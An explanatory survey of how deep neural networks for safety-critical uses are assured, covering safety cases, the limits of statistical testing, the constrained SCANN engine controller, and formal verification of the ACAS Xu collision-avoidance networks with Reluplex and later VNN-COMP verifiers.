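# Assurance of deep neural networks without constraints on learning

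## What assurance requires and three ways to obtain it

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training and only slightly on rules a programmer wrote. Such networks recognise objects in camera images, read medical scans and produce text. Engineers would also like to use them where a wrong output can injure or kill people, such as in cars and aircraft, but someone must first judge whether the network is safe enough for its job. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system meets its safety requirements.

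Researchers have sought that confidence in two broad ways. Some restrict what a network can learn so that it cannot acquire certain dangerous behaviours. Others let it learn freely and gather evidence by analysing the trained network, changing the data or goal of its training, or monitoring it in use. The better approach depends on what the evidence has to support, which safety engineers had defined fairly precisely long before neural networks became common.

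### Hazards, requirements and safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) repeats the standard definitions of a hazard as a potential source of harm and of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Engineers first try to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they reduce its likelihood or severity, and a responsible person or body accepts the remaining risk. A safety requirement states what the system must do, or must never do, for that remaining risk to be tolerable. For example, a car that uses a camera to decide when to brake might be required to detect any pedestrian within a given distance in daylight.

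A safety case brings the requirements and the evidence together. The UK Ministry of Defence defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), also sets the minimum contents of a safety case. Among other things, the writers must show that the safety requirements are valid, that the system meets them or something else compensates for any shortfall, and that a reader can trace each derived requirement back to its source and forward again.

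Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and in that tradition a safety case is developed alongside the system, from first design to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues criticise recent safety cases for the most capable AI models because these rest mainly on the developer's failure to find problems in a finished model. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test flights ended without a crash. If they are right, even good evidence about a finished network is a weak basis for assurance on its own. But engineers make few of the detailed decisions in a neural network themselves, because training determines those details without recording any reasons for them.

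### Tracing requirements to code

With conventional software, engineers can account for their decisions almost line by line. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sorts programs into five levels by the consequences of failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), as Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022). Developers write high-level requirements and refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from without further information. They then write the code and the tests, and record the links between requirements, code and tests in both directions.

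Such a link, or trace, can be as simple as a comment above a function giving the number of the requirement it fulfils (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018, *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*). Traces are useful because they expose gaps. If engineers cannot name a requirement for a function, it may be superfluous or add unwanted behaviour. If no code points back to a requirement, somebody has probably forgotten to implement it. Testers also measure which code the tests never reached, since unreached code is another sign of unintended behaviour or missing tests.

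### Why learned parameters break the trace

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which two inputs, 0 and 1, feed three units. The weights on the second input are 1, −2 and 1, and every bias is zero, so the three sums are 1, −2 and 1. ReLU then passes 1, 0 and 1 to the next layer.

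A network's parameters, θ, are its weights and biases, and its output for an input x is f(x; θ). Engineers collect examples, each an input with its desired output, and pick a loss function, a formula that gives a single number for how wrong an output is. Training then automatically adjusts θ in small steps that lower the average loss over the examples, L(θ). It changes only these stored numbers, not the program code, and the loss function is not part of the finished product.

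Requirements cannot be usefully traced to a network's stored weights. The code is a short run of multiplications and additions, and a developer could attach a requirement to every line and learn nothing, because the weights determine the behaviour and no one can say which requirement a weight of −2 fulfils. Coverage measurements fail for the same reason. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input exercised 100% of the code. They conclude that a learned model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives, but they find a way for one to qualify at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety, because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply there.

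Aravantinos and Diehl attribute the failure to the kind of problem networks are used for. If engineers could break "recognise pedestrians" into low-level requirements, they could program the pieces themselves. They use networks for problems where decades of such attempts gave worse results. Aravantinos and Diehl propose instead tracing whatever determines the weights, including the training data. Engineers would split a requirement about obstacles in towns into cases such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and link each training image to its case. This would justify including each image, but it wouldn't explain what the network does with it.

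The gap has persisted. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, describe a move from deduction to induction, in which training infers rules from data instead of programmers writing them, so the specification must also cover the data and the learning process. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) still reports that tracing breaks down for learned systems, and attributes this to a lack of determinism. That explanation seems slightly wrong, because a classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. The statistical element is in what a European aviation study, which the paper quotes, calls "the link between requirements and implementation".

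### Why testing alone falls short

If nobody can determine a network's behaviour from its parameters, the obvious alternative is to run it many times and count its mistakes. This works well for modest requirements, but the strictest ones would need more runs than is feasible.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, the binomial model that Butler and Finelli use in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper of 1993. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance equals 0.05:

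(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure thus support a claim of at most about 3 failures per thousand. If each hour of operation counts as a trial and the limit is one failure per billion hours, the system has to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that a limit of that size is the one people quote most often for civil airliners. The limit is strict, but a system that just meets it still has about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. Butler and Finelli worked with a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They put the expected duration of a statistically sound trial at 342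 years, even with 10,000 copies on test at once.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a Bayesian argument, in which an observer updates a prior belief on the evidence. An observer who begins in ignorance and then sees t₀ hours without failure should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the system therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another thousand, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion.

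The mismatch looks worse when each trial is a single input. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli convert their target into a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If an image classifier labels 10,000 independent test images without an error, the result is evidence only that its error rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is eleven orders of magnitude above that target. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because one misread video frame rarely causes an accident and neighbouring frames resemble each other. But allowing for these differences is unlikely to close so large a gap.

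Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough either. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini took from a command and control system, increasing the testing time nearly twelvefold increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold, because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves rare ones undetected. Each fix can also introduce a new fault. The usual fix for a network is more training, which may change its output on any input, so earlier failure-free tests become much weaker evidence of reliability.

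Confidence at these levels has to come partly from elsewhere, but Littlewood and Strigini see limits in the other sources. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 11/12 after ten successes. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Redundancy has limits too. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There is little reason to expect networks that have learned from the same images to fail more independently.

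Computers have since become fast enough to simulate very long tests. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that this helps, but add that confidence then depends on the test equipment and on whatever decides which outputs are correct. For a network that reads images, that decision usually depends on human labels, which also contain mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it, which is a reason to design systems from the beginning so that they allow such evidence to be collected.

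### The three routes

Let Θ be the set of all parameter values that a network could take. Ordinary training searches Θ for a θ that makes the loss L(θ) small. The routes to assurance differ in what they do to that search:

- Constrained learning: minimise L(θ) over θ in C, where C is a smaller set inside Θ.
- Modified training: minimise a changed loss L′(θ) over θ in the whole of Θ.
- Post-hoc analysis: take the trained parameters θ̂ as given and study f(x; θ̂).

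In constrained learning, engineers choose C so that every network in it has a property they need. For example, if they keep all the weights of a ReLU network non-negative, its output can never fall when one of its inputs rises. This holds for any training data and however badly training goes, which is why the safety researchers Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly demanded limits on learning for safety-critical networks. However, a constrained network may fit the data less well. The lowest loss within C can equal the lowest loss within Θ but never be lower, and if the task needs a function outside C, the network cannot learn it.

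Modified training discourages a behaviour without excluding it. Engineers may add altered examples to the data or a penalty to the loss. With a penalty, the loss becomes L′(θ) = L(θ) + λR(θ), where R measures the unwanted behaviour and λ sets the penalty's weight. Every network in Θ remains a possible outcome, so the new objective guarantees nothing about the trained network, and someone still has to test that network or prove something about it.

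Post-hoc analysis studies what the parameters do without changing them. It includes formal verification, which mathematically proves that a network meets a stated property for every input in a stated set, and attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Its conclusions concern one particular θ̂, so the analyst has to start again after retraining.

This is a working division, and its boundaries are not sharp. A penalty with a very large λ acts almost like a hard limit. Every architecture excludes some functions, so the word "constrained" is useful only where engineers chose the exclusion to secure a stated property. Schwalbe (2023), in slides on safety methods, uses a different division: changes to the learning goal, changes to the training process, verification, and protection at the level of the whole system.

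A run-time monitor belongs to that last group. It is a separate component that checks a network's inputs, outputs or effects and can reject them or hand over control. This limits what the system does, for example by keeping a bad output from reaching the brakes. It does not restrict what the network learns, so a monitored network can still count as a case of unconstrained learning.

### Transparency and robustness

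Much of the evidence, whatever its route, concerns one of two properties. The first is transparency, the degree to which people can find out what a network computes and what its outputs depend on. It is the closest available substitute for a trace, because an engineer who knew what a group of weights computed could ask which requirement those weights served.

A network is robust if small or expected changes to an input do not cause wrong outputs. Networks are often not robust. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, and Huang and colleagues note that people sometimes cannot see the alteration. Ordinary testing gives little protection against an attacker, who does not pick inputs at random, because the 3/n bound holds only for inputs that arise as they would in normal use.

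A precise claim of robustness needs a measure of how far an input may change. That measure is the perturbation radius, ε. A classifier is robust at an input x if it gives the correct label to x and to every altered input x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, while the L₂ norm is the straight-line distance across all pixels. If brightness ranges from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 in the L∞ norm allows each pixel to change by up to 1% of that range. A proof for that neighbourhood does not cover fog, a tilted camera or a different image.

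### How earlier surveys divided the field

Most surveys sort methods by the property they address or by the stage of development when engineers apply them. *Transparency and Reliability Assurance Methods for Safeguarding Deep Neural Networks* (Haedecke and Pintz, 2022) groups them under transparency, robustness, and uncertainty estimation, which concerns how far to trust a particular output. Huang and colleagues reviewed 202 papers on verification, testing, adversarial attack and defence, and interpretability. They warned that attacks and defences, though useful, do not alone provide the clear evidence that certification needs. Tambon and colleagues sorted 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 into robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and direct certification. They found that researchers mostly studied these areas separately.

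Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, followed the order of development instead, from data management through model learning and verification to deployment. The separate specialisms are a practical problem for anyone writing a safety case. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) observes that most safety mechanisms deal with a single weakness, so the argument for a complex system will often need several.

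Work under the same heading can rest on very different evidence. Under robustness, for example, one team may bound the weights before training, which can support a claim about every network that the training could produce. Another may train on altered images, which gives it a reason to expect the network to be more robust. A third may take a network that someone else has trained and prove that a property holds for that network on a stated set of inputs.

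## An engine controller whose learning was bounded by rules

In the early 2000s, Kurd and Kelly of the University of York designed a neural network that could keep learning inside a working machine while staying within a region of behaviour that engineers had judged safe. They called it the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN) and tried it on a simulated jet engine. It is a clear case of constrained learning because the limits came directly from a hazard analysis and applied to every adjustment the network made in service.

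### Why networks stayed in advisory roles

By 2003, industry was using neural networks in medicine, process control and defence, but mostly to advise, with the final decision made elsewhere. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, published that year, Kurd and Kelly attributed this limited role to the lack of a convincing safety argument. Researchers had concentrated on making networks more accurate, but an assessor could not tell from a network's accuracy what it would do on untested inputs.

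The standards of the time were just as cautious. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, level 1 allows up to about one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 up to about one in 100 million. The York group read the standard as allowing neural networks in safety-critical systems only at level 1. Britain's Defence Standard 00-55 of 1996 required a software safety case supported by both analysis and testing. Developers could test a neural network but had almost no way to provide the required analysis.

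Engineers were slow to fill this gap. Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, narrowed 885 papers to 43. They found 54 proposed methods in those papers but no agreed set of good engineering practices.

### What the safety case had to show

Kurd and Kelly's top claim, G1, is that a network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function. They divided it into four claims that a safety case would have to support:

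- G2: the network computes the intended function, or at least a part of it for which engineers have dealt with the hazards.
- G3: its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not spoil an output that was correct before.
- G4: it tolerates faulty inputs, either by detecting and suppressing them or by staying in a safe state.
- G5: it produces no hazardous output, however poor its input.

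Allowing a partial function in G2 was realistic because engineers who lack a full specification often cannot tell whether a network has learned the whole function.

Most of the evidence then available did not satisfy Kurd and Kelly. An engineer can run a network on test inputs, or vary one input and observe the output, but both methods treat the network as a black box, and Kurd and Kelly did not think such tests could establish G2. Ensembles, which combine several differently developed networks so that one may compensate for another's errors, had the same weakness. They improved results on test data, but nobody could say what function any member network computed.

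They also gave little weight to records that a team had followed certain steps, and wanted evidence about the product itself. Writing a network in a formal language, for example, might prevent coding mistakes, but it does not determine what the network will learn. They still expected the safety case for a highly critical system to need tests as well as analysis.

The York researchers' case for constraining learning follows from that demand for analysis. Engineers cannot interpret ordinary weights, so the researchers looked for a structure in which each parameter had a meaning. But if the network keeps learning in service, the next adjustment may still invalidate the analysis. Engineers can freeze the network before use, as Kurd and Kelly mention, but it then cannot adapt to a changing environment. If they let it keep learning, they have to restrict the learning so that the analysis covers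 every state the network can reach.

The argument is strong for networks that learn in service but weaker for frozen networks, where it depends entirely on whether engineers can analyse ordinary weights. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly saw no method of analysis good enough for certification.

### How the rules limit learning

Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2004), in *Exploiting Safety Constraints in Fuzzy Self-organising Maps for Safety Critical Applications*, built SCANN from an existing design, the fuzzy self-organising map. This network's parameters form a list of if-then rules, such as "if the speed is low, set the angle to 32 degrees". "Low" is a fuzzy set, so a speed can belong to it to any degree between 0 and 1. Plotted against speed, the degree forms a triangle that rises from one edge of the set to a peak and falls to the other edge.

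For an input x, the network first works out the degree μᵢ(x) to which each rule i applies. Each rule then recommends an output, and the network averages the recommendations, giving more weight to the rules that apply more strongly:

yᵢ = aᵢ₀ + aᵢ₁x

y = Σ μᵢ(x) yᵢ / Σ μᵢ(x)

Learning can change the numbers aᵢ₀ and aᵢ₁, which determine what a rule recommends, and the edges of its fuzzy set, which determine where it applies. Engineers can therefore work out the function from the parameters at any time. They can also set limits on each rule. If every rule's output must stay between a minimum and a maximum, a weighted average of the active rules cannot fall below the lowest minimum or rise above the highest maximum. Limits on slope need more care where two rules overlap, so SCANN replaces the average there with a transition function that must also obey the limits.

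Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller cools a tank of water and one of its rules is "if the water is warm, open the valve to 50%". Hazard analysis has shown that opening the valve less than 40% lets the tank overheat and opening it more than 70% puts too much pressure on a pipe, so the rule's output must stay between 40% and 70%. A faulty training example gives 90% as the correct value, and each learning step moves the output a tenth of the remaining distance to 90%. The output rises from 50% to 54%, then to 57.6%, and reaches 68.7% after six steps. The seventh step would take it to 70.9%, so the network rejects that step. A step half that size would be accepted, since it reaches only 69.8%, but no sequence of steps can take the output past 70%.

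SCANN enforces its limits by testing each adjustment on a temporary copy of its parameters. If the copy breaks no limit, it replaces the original. Otherwise, the network discards the copy and keeps the training example for later, when the adjustments are smaller. Here the allowed set C contains the parameter values that satisfy every limit. A network that starts in C and accepts only adjustments that end in C can never leave it, whatever data it receives. This proof by induction is about as strong as evidence for a learning system gets. But it covers only the listed limits, so if the hazard analysis missed a danger, C may contain networks that cause it.

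Before certification, the network learns without these limits and may add new rules, because it may have to pass through unsafe settings to reach safe ones. Engineers then extract the rules, repeat the hazard analysis on each rule and set its limits. If the network breaks any limit, they train it further.

### The engine study

In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) tested the method on a computer model of the Rolls-Royce Spey engine. They replaced one small controller, which sets the angle of the inlet guide vanes that direct air onto the compressor's rotating blades. If the angle is wrong, the engine can surge, meaning that violent pulsations in the airflow cut its thrust or even destroy it.

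The existing controller used one input, the speed of the high-pressure shaft as a percentage. It held the vanes at 32° below 78% speed and at 10° above 91%, and varied the angle linearly in between. This schedule was safe but not necessarily the best for performance.

Kurd and Kelly applied a fixed list of guide words, such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse", to the vane angle and its rate of change to identify possible failures. This gave eight failure modes. The angle can be too high or too low. An output can be missing, or appear when there should be none. The angle can rise or fall when it should not, and it can change too fast or too slowly. The engine model already clipped the angle to between 0° and 40°, but these fixed limits were not enough because the safe range depends on the speed.

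The network started with two rules and added two more while it was trained on 91 points from the existing schedule. In the final version, the angle had to stay between 25.3° and 32° at low speeds and between 9.87° and 15° at the highest. At speeds in between, it had to fall by 1° to 2° for each percentage point increase in speed. Further conditions ensured that every valid speed was covered by one or two rules. The engine model was deliberately inaccurate, so these figures do not describe a real Spey.

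The network then learned from four sets of data in turn. One repeated the existing schedule, and another contained a schedule Kurd and Kelly had hand-tuned for more thrust. The other two contained hazardous data, and for one of these Kurd and Kelly also set the learning rate so high that training became unstable. They ran each resulting controller through a hard acceleration and deceleration. The surge margin in the table measures how far the engine is from surging.

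| Measure | Limit | Existing schedule | Tuned for thrust | Hazardous data | Hazardous data, unstable training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure surge margin | at least 5% | 6.96% | 5.19% | 7.39% | 5.17% |
| Low-pressure surge margin | at least 5% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 10.51% | 9.48% |
| Turbine blade temperature | at most 1,713°C | 1,558°C | 1,559°C | 1,544°C | 1,559°C |
| High-pressure shaft speed | at most 101% | 100.5% | 100.5% | 100.6% | 100.5% |
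| Low-pressure shaft speed | at most 101% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 89.29% | 91.9% |

All four controllers met every limit, including the two that had learned from hazardous data. The tuned schedule raised average thrust from 20.1 to 21.3 kilonewtons, or about 6%, but cut the surge margin from 1.96 percentage points above the limit to 0.19.

These results are weaker evidence than the proof. The proof concerns the vane angle, but surge depends on the whole engine, and only a hazard analysis and a few simulated runs link the two. The study also includes no unconstrained network trained on the same hazardous data, so it does not show how much harm the limits prevented. The safety results in the table are for an engine without wear, although wear was a main reason for wanting a controller that learns.

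The limits may not have needed to be inside the network. For a controller this simple, a separate limiter could hold the angle to the same speed-dependent range without constraining learning. Kurd and Kelly thought built-in constraints were more powerful and practical than safety monitors, which in their view made little provision for functions that adapt. Building the limits in also keeps the rules readable, and the log of rejected adjustments can help with maintenance. Repeated rejections mean that either the data are poor or part of the engine, such as the mechanism that moves the vanes, may be failing.

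### What the limits cost

Kurd and Kelly warned as early as 2003 that limiting a network so that engineers can argue for its safety might over-constrain its performance. The limits on the engine controller were tight. Each rule could vary its output only within a band between 5° and 13° wide, close to a schedule that engineers already had, so the network could not have learned a very different schedule.

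The method also needs someone who knows the safe range for every rule. Kurd and Kelly called this the only major challenge and thought it no harder than specifying conventional software. Their view is plausible for guide vanes, whose behaviour engineers understand well. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) presents SCANN as suitable for certified learning in highly critical roles.

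Two years later, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues were more doubtful about SCANN's limits. In *Establishing a framework for dynamic risk management in 'intelligent' aero-engine control* (2009), they pointed out that the limits are fixed in advance and may become invalid in unexpected conditions. For example, a pilot about to collide with another aircraft needs all the thrust the engine can give. They suggested that a surge margin of 1% might then be acceptable, compared with 6.6% in normal flight. A controller held to 6.6% would protect the engine but put the aircraft at greater risk.

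Kurd and colleagues proposed a system that would revise the limits in flight, using a detailed model of the engine to predict the effect of each change. This would make the controller more flexible, but the safety argument would then depend on the model's accuracy and on the software that chooses new limits. They acknowledged that much work remained.

They also conceded that it is impractical for engineers to determine such limits when a controller has several inputs. One reason is that SCANN needs a rule for every combination of fuzzy sets, so n inputs with k sets each require kⁿ rules. With seven sets per input, a controller needs 7 rules for one input, 49 for two and 2,401 for four, and each rule needs its own hazard analysis.

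Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. If each pixel is classed only as "dark" or "bright", there are 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, or about 10²³⁶. A cleverer encoding could reduce that number, but engineers would still not know what the rules should contain. They can specify a safe range of vane angles for a shaft speed of 95%, but no comparable range for a bright pixel, because its significance depends on all the other pixels. Adler and colleagues note that deep networks are attractive because they accept images and speech directly, without people first having to define the features that matter. Later designers of restricted networks therefore looked for guarantees that do not depend on rules about individual inputs.

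An ordinary network could find the pedestrians and give a SCANN only the distance to the nearest one. The rules would then be easy to write, but Kurd and Kelly guaranteed a safe output only when the input is itself free of hazards. If the first network fails to detect the pedestrian, the SCANN will produce an output that is correct for an empty road but may be unsafe for the actual one.

Language is harder still, because a language model reads text as numbered word fragments, and the numbers are only labels, so "low" and "high" have no meaning for them. Its output has no safe range either. The same sentence about a dose of medicine can be right for an adult and dangerous for a child, and a limit that separated the two cases would have to depend on what the sentence means and who is asking.

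## A collision-avoidance network checked by proof after training

The networks, which output turning instructions for a drone to avoid another aircraft, learned without the kind of restrictions Kurd and Kelly placed on their engine controller. Researchers looked for proofs only after training. They could do this because each network has just five inputs, and engineers can specify in advance what it should do in many situations. SCANN would have been awkward to use because five inputs with seven fuzzy sets each would need 16,807 rules.

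### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its planned successor is ACAS X, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. The designers of ACAS Xu treated an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions under uncertainty. A computer scored each manoeuvre in each situation in advance and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system only looks up its situation and chooses the manoeuvre with the best score.

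The table is too large for the computers on board. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives its size as over 2 GB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers had already thinned the table by a factor of about 180 to reach that size, and that a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

Engineers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks took up less than 3 MB. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The network's inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed),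 weak left and weak right turns at 1.5° per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3° per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also gives an output for every point between them, and any of those outputs could be wrong. Developers had earlier tested collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about two failures per million encounters, and that bound would apply to real traffic only if the simulations resembled it. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for networks and turned to formal verification.

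### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Their program, also called Reluplex, checks a property by searching for a counterexample, an input in the stated set for which the network violates the property. If the search covers every possibility and finds no counterexample, the property holds.

Apart from its ReLUs, a network only multiplies and adds. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, can handle those operations quickly. Each ReLU, however, is either active and passes on its sum, or inactive and outputs zero. The problem is linear once every ReLU's state is fixed, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

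Reluplex delays choosing whether each ReLU is active or inactive. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after working on the same ReLU five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to leave all the others with only one possible state. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units.

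Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on as many as 45, which made 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in five. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing altogether. They included the following:

- If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved two properties of this kind on all 42 networks it checked, in about 8 hours for one and 3.5 hours for the other.
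- If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. The proof for one network took 5.4 hours.
- If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 of 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.
- If the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network advises either the same turn or "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which this was false.

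The last result exposed a real disagreement between the network and the table that simulations had also shown. The plan was to retrain the network, which would mean repeating all its proofs.

Reluplex could also prove robustness around a given input, but the time this took grew quickly with the perturbation radius. For one input, the proof took six seconds at a radius of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1. For another, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 but proved there was none within 0.025.

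Katz and colleagues also showed why no verifier is likely to be fast every time. Take a logical formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to check a clause:

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up the results for n clauses can output n only if some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Anyone who can verify networks can therefore solve this logic puzzle, known as 3-SAT. Verification is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large class of equally hard problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. But this describes the worst case, and the networks that engineers want to verify may be much easier.

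### How current verifiers work

Most current verifiers calculate limits on what the network can output. If the limits are good enough, they prove the property without any search. A network with two inputs is enough to show the steps. Both x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The claim is that y is never negative.

The quickest method is to pass intervals through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the highest possible h₂ from the lowest possible h₁ shows only that y ≥ −1. This bound is lower than y can go, because h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, while h₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1. The method allows this impossible combination because an interval does not include which inputs produced its endpoints.

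Linear bounds keep that record by expressing each limit as a formula in the inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The other ReLU can be active or inactive, so its graph has a bend, and the verifier draws a straight line above it from one end of the range to the other:

h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

Substituting this into y gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

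The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, so y ≥ −1/2. This bound is better but still does not prove the claim, because the straight line lies above the true curve near the bend.

The verifier now splits the problem at the bend, a method called branch and bound:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂, which is never negative.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is never negative either.

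Every input belongs to at least one of these cases, so the claim is true. The network has two ReLUs, but the verifier had to split only one, because the bounds had already settled the other. In a large network, each split can double the number of cases, so a verifier's speed depends mainly on how many ReLUs its bounds can settle and how well it chooses which of the rest to split.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

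An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared these tools since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports seven participating tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a late answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that guesses therefore has to be right at least 15 times out of 16 to avoid a negative total. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of questions gets 100.

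α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won in both years. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and automatically tightens the bounds as far as it can. When it splits a problem into cases, it also uses the condition that defines each case, such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, when computing the bounds for that case. Much of this work runs in parallel on a graphics processor. In 2026 it scored 2,344 out of 2,400 in the main track and answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions.

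Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, looked for counterexamples and tried linear bounds, but never split a case into smaller ones. It found 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Part of the gap is probably due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but much of it must come from the lack of branching.

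The old ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. The competition checks the first four of the 2017 properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all 186 questions, including the single-network question that Reluplex had failed to answer, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. A tool called nnenum answered 183 correctly without a graphics processor, so graphics processors do not explain all of this progress.

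The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on these networks and some others.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
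| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. VGG-16, an image classifier, is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Fifteen proofs took between 9 and 26 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. Vibecheck proved 16 of the 18, and two other tools proved the 15 quick ones.

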